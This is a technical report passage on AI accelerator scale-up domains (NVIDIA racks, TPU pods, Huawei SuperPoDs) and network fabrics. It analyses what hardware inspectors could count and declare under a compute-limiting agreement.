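The performance figures from the original announcement confirm the count of 144 packages. In 2025 Data Center Dynamics reported 100 PFLOP/s per Rubin Ultra in 4-bit arithmetic and 15 exaFLOP/s for the "NVL576" rack. That works out to 150 packages per rack, which is close to 144 and far from 576. It also doesn't support the 288 GPUs that Ohara lists for this version of the rack.

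Two of the product names have since moved to different machines.

| Name | What it meant in 2025 | What it means in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | one Blackwell rack, 72 packages | one Blackwell or Vera Rubin rack, 72 packages |
| NVL144 | one Vera Rubin rack, 72 packages | one Kyber rack, 144 packages |
| NVL576 | one Kyber rack, 144 packages | eight racks, 576 packages |

A permit written in 2025 for one "NVL576" would have covered 144 packages in one rack. Under the 2026 meaning, the same permit would cover 576 packages in eight racks. An agreement can avoid this ambiguity by specifying the number of packages and the number of dies in each, instead of using product names.

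### The reported delay of Kyber

On 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that the 144-GPU Kyber rack had slipped to 2028 because its midplane was difficult to manufacture. SemiAnalysis also expected the NVL576 to arrive late or only in small volumes, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. NVIDIA had prepared a fallback, the NVL72x2, which joined two current racks, but SemiAnalysis said NVIDIA cancelled it after cloud providers objected to its awkward layout and the work of operating it. If these reports are right, NVIDIA has no proven way to build a Rubin Ultra domain larger than 72 GPUs, as James (2026) also concluded in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*.

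NVIDIA denied the report within a day. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported the denial on 7 July, along with the view of suppliers in Taiwan that a delay would not change NVIDIA's chip plans. Three days later, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reported the company's statement that its roadmap was unchanged. In mid-July NVIDIA repeated that its roadmap was intact, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised large deliveries of Vera Rubin. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted that Huang did not address the Kyber delay.

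In August, Ohara published a more drastic account, based on unnamed sources, in which the problem was the Rubin Ultra chip itself. He wrote that the base joining its four dies warped during manufacture, that neither the first prototypes nor a second attempt worked, and that NVIDIA then dropped the original design and gave the Rubin Ultra name to a different configuration. He also noted that Rubin Ultra was missing from the roadmap slide NVIDIA showed at the Computex trade fair in June, which is a matter of public record. The story about the prototypes rests on his sources alone.

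A few days after that, the Russian news item *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти* (2026) described Kyber as postponed by a year but not cancelled, and its future as unclear. It cites a Bank of America estimate of $41.6 million and 124.4 TB of fast GPU memory per rack. That is 864 GB for each of 144 GPUs, less than the 1 TB NVIDIA announced in 2025. The difference may reflect a change in the chip's design, but an analyst's estimate is weak evidence of one.

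Both explanations could be true, since a rack can have a bad midplane and a bad chip at once. SemiAnalysis made specific claims about named products, while NVIDIA replied about its roadmap in general. A delay therefore seems likely, but the 2028 date is one firm's estimate.

The name did return in December 2026, when NVIDIA presented a computer for satellites called Kyber Galaxy. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes it as a redesigned Vera Rubin NVL72. It has 72 GPUs, half as many as the Kyber rack, and weighs about half a tonne. A domain of a given size can evidently shrink to a third of its usual bulk, so an inspector shouldn't rely on weight and volume to recognise one.

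### Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs accelerators called Trainium and joins them into domains called UltraServers. The Trainium2 version, available since December 2024, has 64 chips. The Trainium3 version followed in December 2025 with up to 144 chips in two racks. AWS rates the 144-chip system at 362 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, almost exactly what a GB300 rack delivers with 72 GPUs. A limit on chips per domain would therefore treat two systems of nearly equal speed very differently.

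Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, with domains of up to 1,152 chips. AWS has said that the chip will support NVLink Fusion, NVIDIA's programme for connecting other companies' chips to its network. If it does, an NVLink cable will no longer be proof that the chips it connects are NVIDIA's.

AMD announced its first rack-scale system, Helios, in 2025 and scheduled it for the second half of 2026. Helios has 72 GPUs, like an NVL72, but its rack is twice as wide. AMD advertises 260 TB/s of bandwidth inside the rack, the same figure NVIDIA first gave for Vera Rubin. According to The News International, SemiAnalysis thought the Kyber delay gave AMD and Google a rare opportunity to get ahead of NVIDIA with large systems.

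AMD also backs UALink, an open standard for scale-up networks that competes with NVLink. Its first version, published in April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a domain. Helios will carry UALink messages over Ethernet hardware, so a rule that treated NVLink as the fast network and Ethernet as the slow one would misclassify it. The rule would have to use measured bandwidth instead.

Huawei's domains already span many racks. Its CloudMatrix 384, also sold as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, uses optical links to join 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, 12 for chips and four for switches. Huawei needed many chips because each one is slower than NVIDIA's. It rates the system at 300 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, against 180 for a GB200 rack, so the system has more than five times as many packages but only 1.7 times the speed. Each 910C also has two dies, so the same system could be counted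 as 384 or 768 units.

In September 2025 Huawei announced two much larger successors. The Atlas 950 would have up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and go on sale in the last quarter of 2026. The Atlas 960 would have up to 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets and go on sale a year later. In the Atlas 950, 128 of the cabinets hold 64 chips each, and a customer may install only some of these cabinets. Reports differ on how large the delivered systems are.

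They also differ on which Huawei generation has passed 1,000 deployed units. A thousand of the 384-chip systems would contain 384,000 packages, which is plausible given Huawei's output. A thousand full-size Atlas 950s would contain 8.2 million, several times what outside analysts have thought Huawei could make in a year. If the newer generation has passed 1,000 units, most of them must be far smaller than Huawei announced. A count of deployed SuperPoDs is therefore of little use without the number of chips in each.

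The table lists the domains by maker. "Announced" means that the company has published the size, and says nothing about delivery.

| System | Accelerators in one domain | Racks per domain | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA eight-GPU servers | 8 | part of one | on sale |
| NVIDIA NVL72 | 72 | one (GB200 also in two) | shipping since 2024 |
| NVIDIA Kyber NVL144 | 144 | one | announced, reportedly delayed to 2028 |
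| NVIDIA NVL576 | 576 | eight | announced, prototype built |
| NVIDIA NVL1152 | 1,152 | eight | announced |
| AWS Trainium3 | up to 144 | two | available since 2025 |
| AWS Trainium4 | up to 1,152 | – | due in second half of 2027 |
| AMD Helios | 72 | one, double width | scheduled for second half of 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 900 A3 | 384 | 16 | deployed |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | up to 8,192 | up to 160 | announced for late 2026, delivered sizes disputed |
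| Huawei Atlas 960 | up to 15,488 | up to 220 | announced for late 2027 |

Google's pods reach sizes like Huawei's by a different route, with optical switches that can rearrange the domain.

### What an inspector learns from a rack

Racks are easier to count than chips, which sit out of sight inside trays. A rack is large and heavy, stays in one place, and needs its own power and cooling. An inspector can count the racks in an aisle in minutes, and satellite images of a building's cooling equipment give a rough check on the total.

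The count is much less useful for working out the domains. NVIDIA sells another family of racks, MGX ETL, with the same outer dimensions, power supply and liquid cooling as the NVL72. Its copper spine uses the same kind of cartridge, but carries Ethernet or direct links between a different kind of chip. One version holds 256 Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU domains. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) reports, citing the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, that NVIDIA plans similar racks for early 2027 with the Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long inputs to trained models. They would hold 64 to 256 GPUs, and NVLink would again connect only the eight in each tray.

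NVIDIA's racks for running models at very low latency each hold 256 Groq 3 chips, which are a different type of chip from its GPUs. The direct links between these chips continue from one rack to the next. NVIDIA says several of these racks can work as a single engine and gives no fixed limit on the group's size.

Eight NVIDIA racks that look the same to an inspector could be quite different systems. They may be eight NVL72s, with 576 GPUs in eight NVLink domains. If optical NVLink joins the racks, as in the planned NVL576, the same 576 GPUs form one domain. If they are the denser Ethernet racks, they hold 2,048 Rubin GPUs in 256 domains of eight. DeepSeek trained V3 on the same arrangement, but each Rubin GPU is about four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as the chips DeepSeek used.

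## TPU pods and optical switching

Every GPU in an NVIDIA rack connects to the same set of switches, and the domain normally includes only the GPUs cabled to them. In a Google pod, each TPU connects directly to a few neighbouring TPUs, and optical switches with movable mirrors determine which racks are neighbours. A pod can cover dozens of racks, and software can divide it differently for every job.

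The most detailed public accounts are two papers by Google engineers about TPU v4, a chip that Google put into service in 2020. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the hardware, and *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that operates it. Google has since released several faster generations, so the sizes and speeds in both papers are out of date. Google still uses mirror-based optical switches, which also connect the racks of the newest generation, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*.

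### From a rack to a pod

A TPU v4 pod is built from cubes of 64 chips, four along each edge, and each cube fills one rack. Copper cables inside the rack connect each chip to its neighbours in three directions. Google's engineers also considered cubes of 512 chips, but those would have needed several racks.

Chips on the outside of the cube have no neighbour on at least one side, so 16 links point outwards from each of the six faces. These 96 links leave the rack over optical fibre because copper can't reach far enough. Optical links cost more than ten times as much as copper ones, which is a good reason to use copper for the short links inside the rack.

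The fibres run to 48 optical circuit switches. Inside each switch, tiny mirrors redirect the light from one fibre into another. The switch does not read the data, whereas the switches in an NVIDIA rack direct each packet separately. Every cube has two links to every switch, one from each of two opposite faces, so 64 cubes fill 128 ports on each switch. Another eight ports are for tests and repairs.

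The mirrors can join a face of any cube to the opposite face of any other cube, wherever the two racks stand. Software connects cubes in lines and links the last cube in each line back to the first, so every line of chips forms a ring. A three-dimensional grid of such rings is a 3D torus. A full-size v4 pod is a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips, or 4,096 chips in 64 racks.

Few jobs need a whole pod. A slice is the part of a pod assigned to one job, and the user specifies its shape, such as 8 × 8 × 16 chips. Google's job scheduler, Borg, picks healthy idle cubes. Another program, the Pod Manager, gives each cube a position in the slice, works out which cube faces must connect, and commands the switches to make any missing connections. After every machine is tested, a separate program gives each chip a table of routes to the other chips in the slice. The shape stays the same until the job ends.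 Slices smaller than a cube don't use the optical switches, since all their links are copper.

The mirrors move in milliseconds. Rearranging the cubes takes around ten seconds altogether, according to Google's report on its first Gemini model, as reposted by HackerNoon. An operator can therefore change the size of a domain during an inspection.

### What a torus gives and costs

Data travels between any two GPUs in an NVL72 through a single switch. In a torus, data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. A TPU v4 chip has six links that each carry 50 GB/s one way, for a total of 300 GB/s. A message that travels three hops uses capacity on three links.

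In a torus, the bandwidth each chip has for all-to-all traffic, the pattern that mixture-of-experts traffic follows, falls as the slice grows. The average distance in a ring of n chips is n/4 hops, so in a torus of n × n × n chips it is 3n/4. That is three hops in a single cube (n = 4) and 12 in a full v4 pod (n = 16). If every chip sends equal amounts to all the others, each can send at most 300/3 = 100 GB/s in the cube and 300/12 = 25 GB/s in the pod. Zu and colleagues measured 76 GB/s on a single cube.

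Traffic between neighbours isn't affected in the same way. In an all-reduce, chips can pass partial sums around a ring, each sending only to the next, so a longer ring adds delay without taking bandwidth from any chip. According to StorageReview, developers typically take advantage of this by running data parallelism along one direction of the torus, tensor parallelism along another and the pipeline along the third. A model that spreads its experts over 64 chips, as DeepSeek-V3 does, could keep the whole expert exchange inside one cube.

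The shape of a slice matters as well as its size. A developer with 512 chips can ask for a cube of 8 × 8 × 8, which is best for all-to-all traffic, or a long block of 4 × 4 × 32, which may suit a pipeline. Jouppi and colleagues searched for the best shape and division of work for one language model on 512 chips, and the result ran 2.3 times as fast as a novice's choice. For GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, the search result ran 1.2 times as fast as an expert's choice. The mirrors can also "twist" a torus without any recabling by connecting the ends of its rings at an offset, which shortens the longest paths. On a 128-chip slice, this raised all-to-all throughput by 63%.

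In exchange, Google can connect many chips at low cost. The switches, fibres and other optical parts account for less than 5% of a v4 pod's cost and less than 3% of its power. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that Google would have needed 568 InfiniBand switches instead of 48 optical ones to connect the same 4,096 chips.

Google's engineers also simulated a v4 pod in which only groups of eight chips shared the fast network and InfiniBand joined the groups. An all-reduce would take 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but because communication is only part of a training step, they write that the overall slowdown "might be as little as ~10%". That figure is the low end of an estimate, and the simulation ignores the time that host processors spend handling messages. Still, the engineers had reason to stress the advantages of their own network. If they are even roughly right, Google could have split a v4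 pod into 512 domains of eight chips and still got most of its training done.

Google has dropped the torus in the TPU 8i, its new chip for running trained models. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) explain in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that a packet in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to reach the farthest chip. The TPU 8i's network, called Boardfly, needs at most seven. Four chips form a board, eight boards connected by copper form a group of 32 chips, and optical switches join up to 36 groups. Each group is a rack, according to xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*. The TPU 8t, the training chip of the same generation, keeps the torus.

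### Failures and spare cubes

Cubes also solved a reliability problem. A training job normally stops if any one of its machines fails, and a v4 pod has 1,024 host machines with four chips each. If each host works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 1,024 work at once only about 1/30,000 of the time. Older pods had fixed cables, so a job needed an unbroken block of healthy chips. With mirrors, the software only needs enough healthy cubes, wherever they are in the pod. Under the same assumptions, all 16 hosts in a cube work at once 85% of the time, so an average of 54 of the 64 cubes are usable.

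A slice of 48 cubes (3,072 chips) is therefore much easier to schedule than a full pod, and Google's users seem to have chosen slice sizes accordingly. Jouppi and colleagues list the slices in use on one day in November 2022. About 29% were smaller than a cube, and another 14% were exactly one cube. The largest size listed was 3,072 chips, at 5.7%, and no larger size reached 0.1%. But Zu and colleagues mention pre-training jobs that take almost the entire pod. For the largest version of the first Gemini, Google kept a few cubes in each pod on standby.

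The chips assigned to a job change if it runs for weeks. Zu and colleagues report that 0.08% of machines fail on an average day, or nearly one per pod. After a failure, Borg stops the job, and the software swaps the faulty cube for a spare and restarts the job from its last saved state. A declaration listing the serial numbers of the chips in a pod-sized slice could therefore be out of date the next day.

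Switches fail less often, about once every 52 days per pod at the reported rate, but each failure affects every cube. Each cube loses one of the 16 links on each of two opposite faces. Jobs can keep running because the chips route packets around the missing links, with one hop in a different direction. This rerouting cut all-to-all throughput by 8% on a single cube. Across nine Google workloads, training steps took 0.5% to 8.6% longer.

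An inspector would therefore learn as little from a missing optical switch as from a missing switch tray in an NVL72, because the 4,096 chips would still form one domain, with slightly less bandwidth.

### Pod sizes since TPU v4

The table compares the v4 pod with current ones. Ironwood is the seventh generation, and TPU 8t and 8i are the two main chips of the eighth.

| Pod | Chips | Memory per chip | Memory per pod | Scale-up bandwidth per chip | Peak speed of pod | Cloud availability |
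|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 34 GB | 141 TB | 2.4 Tb/s, one way | 1.1 exaFLOP/s (16-bit) | history, in service from 2020 |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 192 GB | 1.8 PB | 9.6 Tb/s | 42.5 exaFLOP/s (8-bit) | general |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | 216 GB | 2.1 PB | 19.2 Tb/s | 121 exaFLOP/s (4-bit) | "coming soon" |
| TPU 8i | 1,152 | 288 GB | 332 TB | 19.2 Tb/s | 11.6 exaFLOP/s (4-bit) | "coming soon" |

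*PB is petabytes, or thousands of terabytes. The TPU 8i totals count all 1,152 chips.*

The TPU 8i's entry in the bandwidth column is uncertain because *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) gives 19.2 Tb/s without specifying whether that covers one direction or both. If it covers both, as makers' scale-up figures usually do, each chip can send 1.2 TB/s, less than a Rubin GPU can send inside its rack. If it covers one, the TPU's link is much faster than the Rubin GPU's. Bandwidth has grown fourfold since v4 if the figure covers both directions, and eightfold if it covers one.

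Google advertises the 8t pod as having nearly three times the compute of its predecessor, Ironwood, but this compares the 8t pod's 121 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic with Ironwood's 42.5 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the chip's main calculating unit. On that basis, the 8t pod would reach about 60 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, around 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood.

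Ironwood is the largest of these pods in general service. In late August 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed Ironwood and the older Trillium chip as generally available, and both eighth-generation chips, 8t and 8i, as "coming soon". In November, Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reported the same "coming soon" label for 8t, 8i and two new variants. The labels describe availability to cloud customers, and Google may already be using the "coming soon" chips itself.

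As with NVIDIA's Rubin, the chip model doesn't determine the size of its domain. Ironwood comes in pods of 256 or 9,216 chips, according to Google Cloud, a 36-fold difference. One of the new variants, the TPU 8tx, has the same silicon as the 8t but connects it in a Boardfly network. Google has not published the 8tx's pod size.

### The same pod on Monday and Tuesday

An Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips would have 144 cubes if it kept TPU v4's 64-chip cubes, its 96 outward links per cube and its rule that each side of a large slice is a multiple of four chips.

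A developer who wants about 9,000 chips for one training run can use a 16 × 20 × 28 torus, which has 8,960 chips in 140 cubes. The pod's other four cubes are spares. All the chips in the torus share one fast network, and any of them can read the memory of any other.

The job ends overnight, and on Tuesday the scheduler divides the same 140 cubes among 47 jobs: one of 1,024 chips, four of 512, ten of 256, twenty of 128 and twelve of 64. Each cube takes part in 48 mirror connections, so the change needs at most 6,720 new ones. That is well below the many tens of thousands of connection changes per pod per day that Zu and colleagues report on v4.

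| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1 | 47 |
| Chips in use | 8,960 | 8,960 |
| Largest domain in use | 8,960 chips | 1,024 chips |
| Largest domain the fibres allow | 9,216 chips | 9,216 chips |
| Most 8-bit FLOP one slice could do in a day | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| Cables moved | – | none |

Optical switches can divide a TPU pod into slices without any change to the racks or fibres, but the fast network then has no path from one slice to another. Jouppi and colleagues call this separation "air gapped" and present it as a security benefit for customers who share a pod. NVIDIA's software partitions can similarly divide a rack, but the largest domain an operator can restore with a command is 72 GPUs.

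### What to declare

A declaration could state the largest domain a pod can form, the slices now in use, or both. The maximum is the better figure for a ledger, as it is for NVIDIA's partitioned racks, because it depends on physical connections. A cube without fibres to the pod's switches can't join the torus, whatever commands the operator sends. Slices would be impractical as ledger entries. If each were its own material balance area, every new job would count as a transfer of chips between areas, and a busy operator would have to report transfers constantly.

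A cloud company that rents out only 256-chip slices would then declare the same 9,216-chip domain as a developer training a very large model, but it could form that domain in seconds once its customers' jobs ended.

The maximum still needs a careful definition. Gupta and Mugazambi write that a TPU 8i pod connects up to 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. They don't explain the other 128, which are presumably spares. A declaration should give the number of chips installed, because an inspector can count those but can't easily tell idle chips from active ones. Pods can also go into use in stages. Google couldn't use a TPU v3 pod until all 1,024 chips were installed and tested, but it used each v4 rack as soon as that rack was ready. A half-built pod can be a working domain, so "one pod" could describe very different amounts of hardware in successive declarations.

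The maximum size can also change. Zu and colleagues mention a version of TPU v3 in which Google combined four pods of 1,024 chips into a single mesh of 4,096, with limited routing between them. Any agreement would have to treat new fibres between pods as a change to the declared unit, as it would a delivery of chips.

Google's cloud customers rent slices of a pod and don't control the mirrors in its optical switches, so the pod's operator would have to report for all of them. Until recently, that operator would have been Google. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) now lists customers who install TPUs in their own data centres, although it doesn't give the size of their pods. A state could therefore no longer rely on one company's records to cover every pod on its territory.

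Slices matter if an agreement limits individual training runs as well as hardware. The operator could log each slice's chips, start time and end time, and inspectors could sample the log. In the Monday example, the log would show that one job had up to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP available in a day. Google's software already needs most of this information, because Borg assigns the cubes and the Pod Manager keeps a copy of the current mirror connections. The log would reveal the size and timing of customers' jobs, so operators would want inspectors to read it on site without taking copies. Inspectors would also need an independent way to check the log, because the operator would be the one keeping it.

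Even an accurate log would not show how large a training run had been. The air gap on Tuesday exists only in the fast network, so the 47 slices can still exchange data over the ordinary data-centre network. They might belong to 47 customers, or to one developer who divided a run into 47 parts. Google did this on a larger scale when it trained Gemini across several pods. The log would look the same in both cases unless it also recorded which slices were working on the same model.

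## How many domains one data centre can join in a single run

The length of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the speed the chips sustain, which is the number of chips times each chip's peak speed times utilisation, the share of the peak that goes into useful work. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ FLOP and the chips reach 40% utilisation. NVIDIA rates a Rubin GPU at 35 PFLOP/s for 4-bit training, so a Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 of them, sustains about 1 exaFLOP/s and would take 3.1 years. Google's pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips has a peak of 121 exaFLOP/s and would take 24 days.

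The table repeats the sum for other number formats and for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both totals appear as thresholds in AI laws.

| One domain | Format | Peak, exaFLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 4-bit | 2.52 | 115 days | 3.1 years |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 8-bit | 1.26 | 230 days | 6.3 years |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 16-bit | 0.288 | 2.8 years | 27.5 years |
| TPU 8t pod | 4-bit | 121 | 2.4 days | 24 days |
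| TPU 8t pod | 8-bit | about 60 | 4.8 days | 48 days |
| Ironwood pod | 8-bit | 42.5 | 6.8 days | 68 days |

*All rows assume 40% utilisation. The TPU 8t's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed.*

The 4-bit rows are probably too optimistic, because 40% is a typical utilisation for 16-bit training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43% for 16-bit training. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, report a best utilisation on H100s of 40% in 16-bit arithmetic and 35% in 8-bit.

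A 10²⁶ FLOP run on racks has to join many domains in any of these formats. Finishing in 90 days would take 13 Vera Rubin racks at 4-bit, 26 at 8-bit or 112 at 16-bit. The same run at 4-bit would occupy about 2,550 TPU 8t chips for 90 days, roughly a quarter of a pod, so it would stay within one pod's fast network. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would take a whole pod eight months, so a developer would probably spread it over several pods.

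A smaller run might fit in a single rack. Patel and Nishball estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 20,000 chips. They also estimate that its parameters and optimiser data take up as much as 10.8 TB. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory and could perform the same number of operations in 4-bit arithmetic in about eight months. Even a rule that confined every run to one domain would therefore not reliably keep a developer willing to wait that long below the scale of GPT-4.

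### Layers of switches

Each switch has a limited number of ports, so engineers build a fabric in layers. Chips plug into the bottom layer, and switches in each layer connect to switches in the layer above. If every switch below the top has as much bandwidth going up as coming down, any half of the chips can send data to the other half at full speed. Engineers call this a non-blocking fabric with full bisection bandwidth. An operator can save money by installing fewer links between the upper layers, which is called oversubscription. At a layer with 1:7 oversubscription, the links can carry only a seventh of what the chips below could send.

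A non-blocking network built from switches with *k* ports can join *k*²/2 chips with two layers of switches and *k*³/4 with three. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) applies this to the fastest switches then common in data centres, which have 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, so three layers can join 65,536 GPUs. To join 100,000, an operator must add a fourth layer, oversubscribe the network, or build several independent networks called rails, each serving one GPU position in every server.

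In 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that no one built a fully non-blocking network for a large GPU cluster, because it would need four layers with expensive optical parts between them. Operators instead built "islands" with full bandwidth inside and slower links between them. Developers then used tensor parallelism within each server, pipeline parallelism between servers on the same island, and data parallelism between islands.

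In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, each rack held two eight-GPU servers, and 192 racks formed a block of 3,072 GPUs with full bandwidth between them. (Meta calls this block a "pod", a fourth meaning of the word.) Eight blocks in one building made a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, with 1:7 oversubscription between blocks. Meta trained the largest model, Llama 3 405B, on up to 16,384 of these GPUs. At that size, the run covered 2,048 eight-GPU domains and at least six blocks.

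If every GPU had sent data to another block at once, each would have had only about 57 Gb/s instead of 400, but a block of 3,072 GPUs still had about 22 TB/s to the outside. If the copies of the model within a block add up their gradients first, only one set of sums has to cross between blocks. For 405 billion parameters in 32-bit form, that exchange would take about 0.15 seconds, compared with around six seconds for a training step. Utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384, which Meta's engineers attribute to smaller batches per copy.

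Meta still increased the bandwidth between blocks in its next network. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta cut the oversubscription from 1:7 to 1:2.8 for the generation that trained Llama 4, partly to give developers more freedom in dividing the work. Messages between racks in the same zone of that network still take seven times as long to arrive as messages within a rack, and messages between zones take 15 times as long.

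OpenAI and Microsoft avoided oversubscription by splitting each GPU's 800 Gb/s connection into eight 100 Gb/s links, each to a different switch. Each switch then has 512 ports at 100 Gb/s instead of 64 at 800 Gb/s, so two layers of switches can join 512²/2 = 131,072 GPUs. This design needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network. The eight links connect to eight parallel networks, or planes, and a protocol called MRC spreads every transfer over hundreds of paths. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) also recommends shallow networks with several planes, based on NVIDIA engineers' experience with large training clusters.

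In a non-blocking fabric, a rack's location makes little difference. Araujo and colleagues measured about 770 Gb/s between two machines, whether they were on the same bottom-layer switch or different ones. The delay rose only from 5.1 microseconds on the same switch to 6.5 on different ones. They tested one pair of machines at a time, so the result doesn't show how the network performs under full load, but it suggests that such a fabric has no internal boundary for an inspector to use.

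131,072 GPUs does not seem to be a lasting limit either. Tom's Hardware lists NVIDIA's newer Spectrum-6 switch at 102.4 Tb/s, twice the capacity of the switches in OpenAI's example. The same two-layer network built with Spectrum-6 switches could give each of 131,072 GPUs 1.6 Tb/s. A third layer of 512-port switches would in principle raise the maximum to 33.5 million GPUs, though money and power would run out long before that.

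### What makers say a fabric can link

Google's Virgo, announced in April 2026, is a non-blocking fabric with two layers. Siman-Tov and Singh write that it can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or 14 full pods. Its bisection bandwidth is up to 47 petabits per second. That is about 700 Gb/s for each chip in half the fabric, or 350 Gb/s if Google added both directions together. Bandwidth per chip drops by a factor of about 27 at the edge of a pod if Google counted directions the same way for both networks, and by 14 or 55 if it didn't. At the edge of a Vera Rubin rack, it drops by a factor of about 7.

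At 350 Gb/s per chip, a pod of 9,600 chips has 420 TB/s of total bandwidth to the outside, enough for several pods to exchange the 16-bit gradients of a 10-trillion-parameter model in about a tenth of a second. A developer would therefore lose little by extending a data-parallel run from one pod to 14.

Google also offers Virgo with NVIDIA's racks. Vahdat and Lohmeyer give a maximum of 80,000 Rubin GPUs in a single data centre, or about 1,110 racks. At NVIDIA's ratio of 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW, that many GPUs would need about 200 MW. Two years earlier, Patel and Nishball had written that no single building could power a new cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would have needed 150 MW.

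The two versions of Virgo show how misleading a count of domains can be. The TPU version has 14 domains and a peak of about 1,700 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, according to Gupta and Mugazambi. The GPU version has about 1,110 domains and a peak of 2,800. At 40% utilisation, the first would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 41 hours and the second in 25. The GPU version has about 1.6 times the peak FLOP/s of the TPU version but about 79 times as many domains, so a cap on domains would separate them far more than a ceiling in FLOP/s, which some legal texts use.

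These numbers are capacities, and Google's announcements don't report a training run on a full fabric. Gupta and Mugazambi promise "near-linear scaling performance" on Virgo, but there is no agreed way to test such a claim. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X engineers call for a standard set of benchmarks that operators could run on real clusters, smaller test systems and simulators, and they consider this necessary for the field to progress well.

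### What published runs have used

Even small runs cross many domains. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a model called Solar Open on 60 eight-GPU servers, with three more as spares. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21.9 days of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) on 6,144 GB300 GPUs in NVL72 racks. That is at least 86 racks, or exactly 96 if the developers used 64 GPUs in each, which seems likely because 6,144 divides evenly by 64 but not by 72. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have done about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

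The Beam cluster gave each GPU 400 Gb/s outside the rack, half of what server makers advertise for the GB300. So bandwidth fell by a factor of 18 at the rack's edge instead of 9. Operators can build quite different networks around the same model of rack, so an inspector can't infer the outside bandwidth from the model.

The largest jobs with published sizes are OpenAI's. Araujo and colleagues mention a production pretraining job on 50,000 GPUs and another job on 75,000, both on a cluster of GB200 racks. At 72 GPUs to a rack, the larger job spanned about 1,040 domains. They report that technicians rebooted four upper-layer switches during that job. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) also mentions four such reboots, during the training of a recent frontier model for ChatGPT and Codex, so the 75,000-GPU job probably produced a model that people now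 use. OpenAI has not published how long the job ran or how many FLOP it used. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 75,000 of these GPUs would do 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days.

Meta has tested larger numbers of GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs and a test on 98,000. The test measured how quickly a job recovers from hardware failures, so it is weaker evidence of a complete training run than OpenAI's jobs are.

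| Run or fabric | Chips | Domains | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 480 | 60 servers | training run |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 256 servers | training run |
| Beam | 6,144 | 86 to 96 racks | training run |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 2,048 servers | training run |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | about 4,000 servers | training run |
| OpenAI | about 50,000 | about 700 racks | training run |
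| OpenAI | about 75,000 | about 1,040 racks | training run |
| Meta | about 98,000 | about 12,000 servers | recovery test |
| Virgo with Rubin GPUs | 80,000 | about 1,110 racks | stated capacity |
| OpenAI's two-layer design | 131,072 | about 1,820 racks | design limit |
| Virgo with TPU 8t | 134,000 | 14 pods | stated capacity |

*The Meta rows assume eight GPUs per server, and the OpenAI rows assume 72 per rack.*

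### Failures as a limit on size

Hardware failures became a serious obstacle for Meta at around 100,000 GPUs. One failure normally stops the whole job, as on a TPU pod. Salpekar and colleagues report that the 32,000-GPU job spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which would leave as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

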